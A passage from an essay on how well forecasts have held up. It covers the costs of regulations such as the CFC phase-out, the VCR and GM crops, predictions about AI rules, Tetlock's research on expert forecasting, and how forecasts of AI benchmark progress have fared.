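Suppose nine out of ten regulations cost less than $100 million, but the tenth costs enough to bring the average up to $100 million. A regulator who always forecasts $100 million will be right on average but too high nine times out of ten, so counting overestimates is a misleading test of bias. Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost is also misleading. If the forecast is $100 million and the actual cost is equally likely to be $50 million or $150 million, the forecast is right on average, but the ratio is either 2 or 0.67, which averages 1.33. Simpson tested 18 pairs of forecasts and outcomes in a way that avoids both problems and found no statistically significant bias. Eighteen cases are too few to rule out a moderate bias, but Simpson concluded from them that the forecasts were inaccurate.

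In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) examined 28 studies of 13 major EPA rules and found one reason for the inaccuracy. For nearly 70% of the rules, companies complied in a substantially different way from the one the EPA had expected. A forecast of total cost can still be right in such cases, but only if its errors cancel out.

Even the actual cost of a rule can be uncertain. Later estimates of what the EPA's mercury rule cost power companies range from about an eighth to a little over a quarter of the EPA's forecast, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation. An industry group produced one of the higher estimates. Many coal plants closed after the rule took effect, but fracking had also made natural gas much cheaper, so nobody can be sure how many closures the rule caused.

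All these reviews cover only cases that somebody happened to study. Harrington's team also had an unusually large number of rules that used taxes or tradable permits, and forecasts for those rules were nearly always too high. Even so, it seems reasonable to discount an industry's forecast heavily and a regulator's only slightly, and to expect both to be noticeably wrong.

### What it cost to give up CFCs

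The phase-out of CFCs, chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, shows how forecasts about a single rule can be wrong in both directions. In the 1980s, American companies used CFCs to make more than $100 billion worth of products a year. Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, compared forecasts of the phase-out's cost with the prices users later paid. As the government issued fewer permits to produce CFCs, the price rose until enough users found it cheaper to switch. The price therefore indicates what it cost to give up the last kilogram.

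In May 1986, 16 months before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the research organization RAND published forecasts of what it would cost to cut CFC use. They were much too high for CFC-11, used in foam, and CFC-12, used in refrigeration, but slightly too low for the solvent CFC-113. RAND had not expected HFC-134a to replace CFC-12, because in 1986 nobody had a commercial process for making it. In the early 1990s, carmakers began using it in the air conditioners of most new American cars. The EPA published its own cost forecasts in August 1988, and they were too low. Governments had agreed to halve production by 1998, but in 1990 they decided to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996, so some users had to switch before the cheaper substitutes were ready.

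Harrington's team counted the cost of the CFC rule as overestimated because they used the 1986 forecast, which had influenced the American decision to sign the treaty. With the 1988 forecast, they would have counted the estimate as accurate. Delay can also make an industry's warnings look more exaggerated than they were. If the United States had banned CFCs in 1986, the cost might have been much closer to RAND's figure, since companies spent the next two years looking hard for alternatives.

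Critics of the phase-out expected it to cost far more. Before the 1996 deadline, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, forecast in *The High Cost Of Cool* that it would cost $44.5 to $99.4 billion over ten years in American refrigeration and air conditioning alone. That is $4.5 to $9.9 billion a year, while the National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) put the cost for the whole country at about $2 billion a year. The largest item in the think tank's forecast was car air conditioners, at $28 to $42 billion. According to the Clinton White House's *Stratospheric Ozone*, converting a car often cost far less than some engineers had expected, and in some cases only slightly more than refilling it with CFC-12. The government also found no massive economic disruption.

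Some companies saved money. EPA's *Benefits of the CFC Phaseout* describes electronics manufacturers that found they could clean circuit boards with water, or not clean them at all. AT&T aimed to stop using CFCs by the end of 1994 and stopped in 1993. By 2000, new cooling equipment for large buildings was saving its owners $480 million a year on energy, though they had to pay for the equipment, and some would have replaced their old machines anyway.

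The government was judging its own programme here, and it relied on examples rather than a total of what Americans had spent. Lieberman argued in *Doomsday Déjà vu*, more than ten years after the treaty, that its costs had been and remained substantial. That may be true, since any change to millions of machines is expensive. But the claim that rushed, untested equipment would keep breaking down at the public's expense looks much weaker. The rule's design probably helped. A tax on CFCs rose from $1.37 a pound in 1990 to $5.35 in 1995, and companies could trade production permits, so users had a reason to switch and could choose how.

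### The Boston Strangler and the video recorder

On 12 April 1982 Jack Valenti, the film industry's chief lobbyist, made the opposite kind of prediction when he told a House subcommittee that his industry would suffer terribly unless Congress passed a new rule. He said the video recorder was to film producers and the public "as the Boston strangler is to the woman home alone". Conversable Economist's *How the VCR Wiped out Movies and Television* (2014) reproduces much of his testimony. He wanted Congress to make manufacturers of recorders and blank tapes pay a levy to copyright owners, not to ban the machine. The Congressional Research Service (1984) found general agreement that nobody wanted to forbid home taping.

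Valenti supported his warning with a survey of 250 households. He said that if they kept 56 of the films they had recorded in three days, the country's 2.4 million households with recorders would collect films worth $3.2 billion a year, at $50 each. That comes to about 65 million films, although the printed testimony gives 6.5 million, apparently because somebody dropped a digit. The more serious mistake was to treat these recordings as lost sales, since they amount to 27 films per household, and few families would have spent $1,360 a year on films if they couldn't tape them.

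Congress did not impose the levy, and in 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that people could legally tape television programmes for their own use. In 1986 a witness told the Senate that video recorders would bring the film industry $1.8 billion that year, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. Home video overtook cinemas as the industry's largest source of revenue during the 1980s, according to *The Brave New Ancillary World*. In 2000 videos and DVDs brought in 46% of film revenue and cinemas 26%, according to figures PBS took from the bank ABN Amro.

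Valenti thought of the recorder as a machine for copying and overlooked how much people would pay to rent and buy films. He also told Congress that two-thirds of American households would still lack a recorder in 1990, but about two-thirds owned one that year. Network television, one of the markets he worried about, did collapse, falling from nearly 11% of film revenue in 1980 to less than 1% in 1989. But cable and rented videos are a more likely cause than home taping.

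Warnings about copying are sometimes right. American record companies gave similar warnings about online file-sharing in 1999, when their sales were $14.6 billion. By 2014 sales had fallen to about $7 billion. Some of the fall came from people buying single songs instead of albums, but free copying clearly did a lot of damage. A shared music file was free and as good as the product in the shops, whereas a film taped from television had advertisements in it and was available only long after the cinema release.

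### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Europe's treatment of genetically modified (GM) crops is good evidence for critics who say that regulation stops innovation. The European Union (EU) approved an insect-resistant maize in 1998, but several governments then blocked new approvals until the EU had rewritten its rules. The number of new field trials fell by roughly three-quarters within about four years. The German company BASF waited 13 years for permission to grow a potato modified to produce industrial starch. It got permission in 2010, gave up on the potato in 2012 and moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina. In 2019 farmers grew GM crops on about 190 million hectares worldwide, but only about 0.1 million of those were in the EU, nearly all in Spain.

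Europe seems to have gained little safety in return. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 130 research projects it had funded over 25 years and concluded that GM crops were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred ones. Europeans also feed their farm animals millions of tonnes of imported soya a year, most of it GM, so the rules did not keep GM crops out of the food chain. The economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined the results of 147 studies in 2014 and found that GM crops had on average raised yields by 22%, reduced pesticide use by 37% and raised farmers' profits by 68%.

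The case against the rules has weaknesses, however. The gains in yield were larger in poor countries, so they are weaker evidence of what European farmers missed. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies found no sign that American yields had grown faster since farmers adopted GM crops. Many American farmers also face weeds that have become resistant to the weedkiller used with the most popular GM varieties. European supermarkets removed GM food from their shelves in the late 1990s because customers didn't want it, so regulation was not the only obstacle there. The critics were right that Europe would lose much of its research in this field, but it is harder to say how much of that loss the rules caused, or how much it harmed Europeans.

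### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of Aston University explained why governments so often regulate a technology at the wrong time. They can easily change a new technology but cannot foresee what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was leaded petrol, which the United States could have banned cheaply in 1925. By the time there was good evidence of harm, refineries and tens of millions of cars depended on lead.

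Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended making decisions that are easy to reverse and actively looking for signs that they were wrong. He also thought governments should keep alternatives available so that they don't depend on a single technology.

The dilemma is only a tendency. Molina and Rowland foresaw the damage from CFCs before anyone had observed it, and replacing the chemicals proved manageable even though whole industries used them. The biologists at Asilomar acted early, with very little evidence, and later relaxed their rules. But rules can become entrenched just as technologies can. By the time Europe had good evidence that GM crops were safe, companies had moved their research abroad and many voters and supermarkets were firmly opposed.

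European lawmakers ran into the first half of the dilemma with AI. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated systems by their use, such as choosing job applicants or grading exams, and had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and lawmakers had to add rules for the models behind it.

### Predictions about AI rules

Most predictions about AI rules are only a few years old, and several concern rules that never took effect.

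| Rule | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | OpenAI, August 2024: it will slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state | Untestable; the governor vetoed it |
| California's SB 53 | Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz, September 2025: it risks squeezing out start-ups and entrenching the biggest companies | Too early to judge |
| EU AI Act | Center for Data Innovation, 2021: it will have cost Europe €31 billion by 2025 | Wrong |
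| EU AI Act | Cédric O, an adviser to the French developer Mistral, 2023: it could kill the company | Has not happened |
| US chip export controls | Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, May 2023: they could do "enormous damage" to American technology companies | Right about sales in China, wrong so far about the industry |
| US "AI diffusion" rule on chip exports worldwide | Nvidia, January 2025: it threatens innovation and economic growth around the world | Untestable; the government withdrew it in May 2025 |

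California's SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take precautions against disasters. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, he argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled some of the best American models. DeepSeek said the computing for the main training run behind R1 cost about $6 million, not counting earlier research. This supports Newsom's doubts about using cost as a threshold, though it doesn't show that cheap models are as dangerous as expensive ones.

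A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It took effect in January 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still have their headquarters in California, so the law has not driven the leading companies away. But SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047, so this is weak evidence about what the earlier bill would have done. McCune's warning can't be judged yet, because it concerns competition over many years, and the law's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Supporters of SB 53 hope that it will make catastrophes less likely, but nobody can judge that either, because a catastrophe was unlikely in any one year with or without the law.

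The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, forecast that the AI Act would cost €31 billion by the end of 2025. The Act's most expensive duties, for "high-risk" systems, had not begun by then, so companies could not have spent the money on complying with them. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the cost study behind the forecast, also objected that the think tank had misused their figures by treating a high estimate, for companies starting with no quality controls, as typical. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties until December 2027 or later. It is too early to judge what those duties will cost or whether they will protect anyone.

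Predictions that AI companies would abandon Europe have done badly so far. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI stayed, and in 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Investors valued Mistral at €11.7 billion in September 2025. Lawmakers had softened the draft after lobbying by Mistral and the French government, so Cédric O could argue that his warning helped save the company. The evidence that European rules delay products is stronger. In 2024 Meta held back some of its models from the EU because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment, although its main dispute was over privacy law.

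The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Some supporters expected the controls to cripple Chinese AI, but the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones. The controls may still have slowed China down. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips, not money, was his company's problem. Chinese companies bought smuggled chips and rented others in data centres abroad, so the gap between Chinese and American models does not show what fully enforced controls would have done.

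Huang's warning about the export controls was half right. In October 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero, but demand elsewhere grew so fast that the company became far more profitable than before the controls. He also predicted that China would build its own chips if it could not buy American ones. Huawei and others are doing so, but China was already trying to become self-sufficient before 2022, and it is too early to say whether the controls will create a serious rival to Nvidia.

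## What set good early judges apart

When Jensen Huang warned about export controls in 2023, he knew as much about AI chips as almost anyone but also had a great deal of money at stake, so listeners had reason both to trust the warning and to discount it. Research on forecasting gives some guidance on which traits deserve weight, though most of it concerns politics and economics. The older technology cases offer a rough check on that research.

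### Foxes and hedgehogs

In the 1980s, Philip Tetlock watched political advisers explain away their wrong predictions about the Soviet Union and decided to track how accurate experts' forecasts were. *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (Tetlock, 2007) reports that 284 experts made about 28,000 forecasts for him. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* puts the total at more than 82,000, apparently because it counts each probability separately and most forecasts consisted of three.

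A typical question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between, and the expert said how likely each was. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and discrimination. Discrimination means giving high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. Most of the experts had doctorates, and they averaged 12 years in their fields.

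In the resulting book, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the experts did slightly better than random guessing, which gave each outcome a one-in-three chance, and far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates. People often overstate the experts' failure by summarizing the book as showing that they do no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. But a simple rule that recent trends would continue beat the experts, and statistical models beat them by much more. The experts were no more accurate inside their own fields than outside them. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that when experts were 90% confident of something, it happened only about 70% of the time.

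Liberals did no better than conservatives, and optimists no better than pessimists. Tetlock concludes in his opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, that "what experts think matters far less than how they think". He describes two styles of thinking, using animals borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs "know one big thing" and apply it everywhere, while foxes "know many little things" and accept that these may conflict. Foxes did better on both measures.

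Part of the difference was how people reacted to surprises. Probability theory gives the amount a forecaster should change a belief after an unexpected result, based on the odds they stated beforehand. According to Collins, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of that amount and hedgehogs by only 19%. Hedgehogs often said that they had almost been right, or that they had made the better mistake. Tetlock adjusted the scoring to allow for such excuses, but foxes still scored better.

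Hedgehogs are still useful in some ways. Their extreme errors tend to cancel out, so the average forecast of a group of hedgehogs was about as accurate as that of a group of foxes. Some hedgehogs also foresaw events that hardly anyone else did, including civil war in Yugoslavia and the dot-com crash, while others predicted a global depression that never came. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner accept that whether the hits are worth the false alarms is a value judgement. Someone might reasonably accept a lot of false alarms to get a warning of catastrophe.

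Foxes also had a weakness. Tetlock asked experts how likely Canada was to break up, then asked again after dividing the possibilities into detailed scenarios involving elections, referendums and recessions. Each expert's probabilities should still have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58 overall and 2.09 among foxes. People tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily imagine how it might happen, and foxes seem especially good at imagining such scenarios.

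### Superforecasters

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began much larger tournaments in which several research groups competed to forecast the same world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran one of the groups, the Good Judgment Project. Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions and found that training in probability and working in a team each made them more accurate.

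After the first year the project put its best 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. These teams significantly outperformed all the others, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports that the superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, on hundreds of questions about a wide range of topics. If their first-year scores had been mostly luck, they should have slipped back towards the average.

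The superforecasters succeeded partly through ability, but they also worked hard, practised, and had good teammates who shared news and questioned each other. Mellers and colleagues therefore call them "partly discovered and partly created". The results are strong evidence that forecasting skill exists and that people can improve it. But the questions covered events only a few weeks to several months ahead, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), whereas someone judging leaded petrol in 1925 needed to forecast decades ahead.

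### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked a few long-range questions in 1988 and 1997. By 2022 the deadlines had passed for all the questions that looked up to 25 years ahead, though a few about nuclear war run to 2047 and 2097. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. One set of questions asked which countries would test a nuclear weapon and declare themselves nuclear powers. Another, from 1997 only, asked where borders would change or regions would break away.

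On nuclear weapons, specialists clearly beat other well-informed people, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They also beat a rule that always predicted no change, and even a rule that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known at the time. The table shows some of the average 25-year forecasts from *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), the same team's reply to commentators.

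| Country | Specialists | Others | Became a declared nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |

The specialists' warnings were therefore selective. They gave higher probabilities to the countries that went nuclear and, apart from Iran, lower ones to the other countries in the table. On borders, specialists did no better than anyone else.

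Accuracy also fell at different rates as forecasts looked further ahead. One way to measure accuracy is to pair a country where the event happened with one where it did not, and see how often the forecaster gave the first country a higher probability. Guessing gets this right half the time. Nuclear specialists got it right 98% of the time at five years and 97% at 25, while other forecasters fell from 93% to 89%. For borders, the figure fell from 86% to 75%.

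Tetlock and colleagues favour the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that expertise helps when causes are regular but not obvious. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and a specialist can check for them. Borders change for too many local reasons for a specialist to check in the same way. The same idea may explain why early judges foresaw chlorine's effect on ozone more easily than the telephone's effect on society.

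The study is small, however. It had 13 forecasters in 1988, including four nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997, including 11 specialists. They spent about a minute on each country. Only three countries went nuclear, so much of the specialists' lead comes from three good forecasts. The researchers also admit that they chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a chance of doing well.

Most forecasters also raised their probabilities too little as the period grew longer. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Forecasters who started at 10% or more usually gave longer-term estimates lower than this formula gives, though nuclear specialists came closest to it.

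Another question, about nuclear war, shows a danger in trusting people with good records. In 1997 the specialists gave war a 5% chance within ten years, and the others gave it 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had broken out by 2007. Over any long period without a disaster, people who thought one unlikely will score better, whether or not they had good reasons.

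For this kind of risk, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If a war breaks out, someone who gave it a 1% chance scores 4.6, twice as bad as the 2.3 scored by someone who gave it 10%. Their Brier scores would be 0.98 and 0.81, which makes the two mistakes look much more alike.

### What Luu's better predictors did

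Luu compared the methods of technology forecasters and reached conclusions much like Tetlock's. Luu wrote nearly all of the analysis before reading other people's. The futurists with very low hit rates relied on a few big ideas, such as exponential growth or the importance of quantum physics, and applied them to subjects they barely understood. They were also too certain, and they advertised their successes without studying their failures.

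Kurzweil, for example, forecast computer performance by extending a curve on a graph without asking what was producing it. Luu recalls that undergraduate courses at the time already taught that making transistors smaller would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed. Paul Ehrlich, a pessimist, made similar mistakes. When the famine he had predicted did not arrive, he changed "the 1970s" in his book to "the 1970s and 1980s", and he later denied having made any predictions.

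Luu's better predictors knew their subjects in detail. Steve Yegge, a programmer at Amazon, made nine gradable predictions about computing in 2004, and about half came true as written. He later complained that readers discussing his record had scored him too generously. In memos from the 1990s, Microsoft's leaders predicted that the web browser would become a platform for other programs, as Windows was, and explained how this could hurt Microsoft. They also criticized themselves for failing to see that incompatibility with older software would doom some of their products.

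Luu points out a serious flaw in the comparison. The weak predictors came from a list that somebody else had compiled. Nobody on it had a good record, so Luu chose the good predictors from memory, and people tend to remember those who turned out to be right. Many equally knowledgeable programmers may have made predictions that failed and been forgotten. Luu's main defence is that Yegge stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him, but this addresses the problem only for Yegge. The evidence against shallow, overconfident forecasting is therefore stronger than the evidence that deep knowledge produces good forecasts.

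### Six possible markers

Readers of an early claim seldom have a scored record of the author's past predictions, so they have to rely on signs visible at the time. Cases from earlier technologies give a rough idea of how useful six of these signs are.

Molina and Rowland could not have suspected that CFCs were a hazard without understanding the chemistry of the stratosphere. But Lovelock, who had measured the gases himself, saw no hazard in them. He knew how much was in the air but had not worked out where it would go. Kaku's training in physics did not make his forecasts about computers accurate either. Knowledge seems to help mainly when it covers the exact question, which may be why Wise found so little connection between general expertise and accuracy.

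People who work on a technology also have facts that outsiders lack. Bell described a telephone network in 1878, when most telephones still worked in pairs. Luu, who joined Google in 2013, found that the importance of mobile phones was obvious from the company's internal data years before many start-ups acted on it. General Groves knew far more about building atomic bombs than the physicists who disagreed with him, yet he expected the Soviet Union to take several times as long to build one as it did.

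Financial interest is a reason to doubt a claim, as Midgley's assurances about leaded petrol and the carmakers' estimate for low-emission cars show, but it doesn't prove the claim wrong. Bell was asking investors for money when he made his excellent forecast, and the makers of saccharin were right that it was safe. Financial interest seems to distort what people say publicly more than what they calculate. Exxon's scientists forecast warming accurately while its chief executive told the public that nobody could.

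A stated mechanism lets other people check the reasoning. The early climate projections came from physics that anyone could examine, and most of them held up. Newcomb's argument against flying machines also had a clear mechanism, and his geometry was correct, but he left out the effect of speed. Szilard found a similar gap in Rutherford's argument within weeks. A correct forecast can also rest on a faulty mechanism. Dixon correctly expected people to back up their files online, but he expected it because home backups would take thousands of floppy disks. Luu notes that larger disks and tapes were already on sale.

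A date makes a forecast easier to score, and Franck's group gave a good one when it estimated that rivals would need three or four years to catch up with the American bomb. Kahn and Wiener also gave a date and a rough probability for their hundred innovations, but more than half of the forecasts failed. Gates's description of the wallet PC got so many details right that it was better than either a list or a date would suggest. Too few of the older forecasts stated probabilities to show whether doing so was associated with accuracy. Luu warns that adding probabilities to a weak analysis only makes it look rigorous.

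Of these markers, public correction of errors is the hardest to fake over a long period. Cerf raised his forecast of internet users within two years, and his new figure was close. Metcalfe corrected himself far more publicly, eating his column in front of an audience, but he still stood by the story. The test is whether the person's later forecasts change, so this marker can't be used to judge a first forecast.

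None of the six would have picked out the good judges reliably. The most informative combination is probably detailed knowledge of the particular question and a mechanism that rivals have tried and failed to break. Pool attributed the best telephone forecasts to forecasters who considered engineering and markets together, which fits this fairly well. But these cases are all famous, so they make a poor sample.

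### Whether skill carries over

Superforecasters were accurate on many topics, so their skill clearly carries over from one short-range political or economic question to another. It is less clear that it extends to technology. Franck's physicists judged well how fast the Soviet Union could build a bomb but judged poorly how Americans would react to one. Luu's best predictors were specialists writing about their own industry, while Tetlock's best forecasters mostly answered questions outside their specialities. The tasks also differed, since a superforecaster estimates the chance of a specific event and Gates was describing how a whole industry might look.

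Tetlock's view of long-range forecasting has changed. In his 2015 book on superforecasters, as quoted by Luu, he wrote that the accuracy of the experts he had studied "declined toward chance five years out". The 2023 article says that the earlier project had not shown that forecasting beyond three or five years is futile. Better evidence supports the later view, at least for things that change slowly. Muehlhauser thought the tournament data were compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining "fairly slowly" over longer periods, but he was extrapolating from questions that closed within months.

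Researchers still lack evidence from people whose short-range and long-range forecasts on the same subjects can both be checked. The XPT, the 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, should eventually provide some. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament's organizers plan to compare participants' accuracy on questions ending in 2024, 2030 and 2050. Until then, a good record of forecasting events a year ahead, such as elections, is only modest evidence that someone's forecasts for the 2040s are reliable.

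### Forecasting by AI systems

AI systems may produce some of this evidence faster, because they can answer thousands of questions. They have also improved quickly at forecasting. In a 2023 tournament, OpenAI's GPT-4 did about as well as someone who answers 50% to every question. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the best AI forecasters had probably become as accurate as skilled humans on ForecastBench, its forecasting test.

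On ForecastBench, a perfect forecaster would score 100 and one who always says 50% would score 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialized AI, 62.8 for an ordinary person and just over 61 for general-purpose language models. Someone who gave a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that did not would match the typical superforecaster, so both humans and machines are still far from perfect.

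The superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and ForecastBench adjusts statistically for difficulty, a method that by its own account becomes less reliable over time. But AI systems have also done well against people on identical questions. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that in August they held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. He works with one of the companies that make these systems, though a year earlier he had argued that they could not compete. He warns that such contests are more like exhibition matches than strict tests.

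He thinks AIs' main advantage is the amount of research they can do. For one question, an AI read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board. An AI can also look up how often similar events have happened, where a person would rely on judgement to save time. Tetlock's experts lacked the habit of checking how often similar events had happened when simple rules beat them.

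Parity on standard questions doesn't yet extend to conditional ones, which ask how likely something is if something else happens first. Many of the most important claims have this form, including Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons and every forecast of what a law will do. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers at the institute told him in November that the systems had probably improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

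Even an accurate conditional forecast may not tell a government what to do. Alexander gives the example of a forecast that the economy will be weak if the Democrats win an election. It may be accurate because a weak economy helps them win, not because their victory weakens the economy. The institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv* to test whether AI systems can tell cause from correlation, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again, which they can't do with history. A system that fails this test should not advise real countries, though one that passes may still struggle with them.

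Both human superforecasters and AI systems have underestimated the pace of AI progress, so parity between them doesn't show that either forecasts it well. Long-range forecasts are also harder to test than short-range ones. Researchers can't give today's models Tetlock's questions from 1997, because the models' training data includes what happened next. They could train a model only on older texts, but would have to make sure that nothing later had slipped in. Without such a test, they will have to wait until 2051 to check the first 25-year forecasts by the systems that reached parity with superforecasters in 2026.

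## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Since 2021, researchers have collected thousands of forecasts about AI test scores, sales and milestones, all with specific dates. Many of those dates have passed, so the forecasts can already be checked. Earlier forecasts were less precise and were usually about events decades away.

### The first predictions

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date the line to one of his books, published in 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many old AI forecasts and read them in context, dates it to 1960. The forecast failed on either date. But in the same passage, Simon wrote that people would keep their greatest advantage in handling rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service, so he was not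 forecasting a world without human work. He made a forecast that is easier to grade in a 1957 talk, when he said a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. It took forty years.

The most extravagant quotation comes from a 1970 article in *Life*, which quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article did contain errors, such as misspelling the name of the robot it described and calling Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky was certainly an optimist. In 1967 he had written that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially" solved within a generation.

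A 1972 survey is better evidence of what the field believed. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. No such computer existed by 2022, so the largest group was right.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the methods of the time would not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser judged the argument largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, though he had expected a poor one before reading it. Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer programmed in the style of the 1960s. Anyone who took those sentences literally would have repeated Rutherford's mistake.

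In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed a collection of past predictions of human-level AI. They found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and that experts' dates resembled those of amateurs and of people already proved wrong. Muehlhauser later examined 65 forecasts from that collection and warned against drawing strong conclusions from them. About 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He also found that few experts after about 1973 described human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, because they remembered the early failures. The common belief that AI researchers have always promised it within 20 years is therefore based mostly on the period from 1956 to 1973.

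### Forecasting test scores

Recent forecasts are often about benchmarks, fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI models. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organized a contest to forecast scores on several of them. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews the contest and its sequel and reports that superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. By the second year machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

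The XPT gave much the same result with 169 participants and a larger set of 172 questions, of which 38 have now resolved. The organizers' summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability that each group assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
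| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Yet across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Most of the questions were about other subjects, and in some of these, change was slower than forecasters expected. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

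Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. Superforecasters tend to assume that things will go on roughly as before, which works well for most of these questions but probably explains much of their trouble with AI.

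Forecasts for 2025 in one survey fared better. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the answers of 421 people. The survey's organizers had recruited them mainly through social media and an AI newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
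| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
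| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

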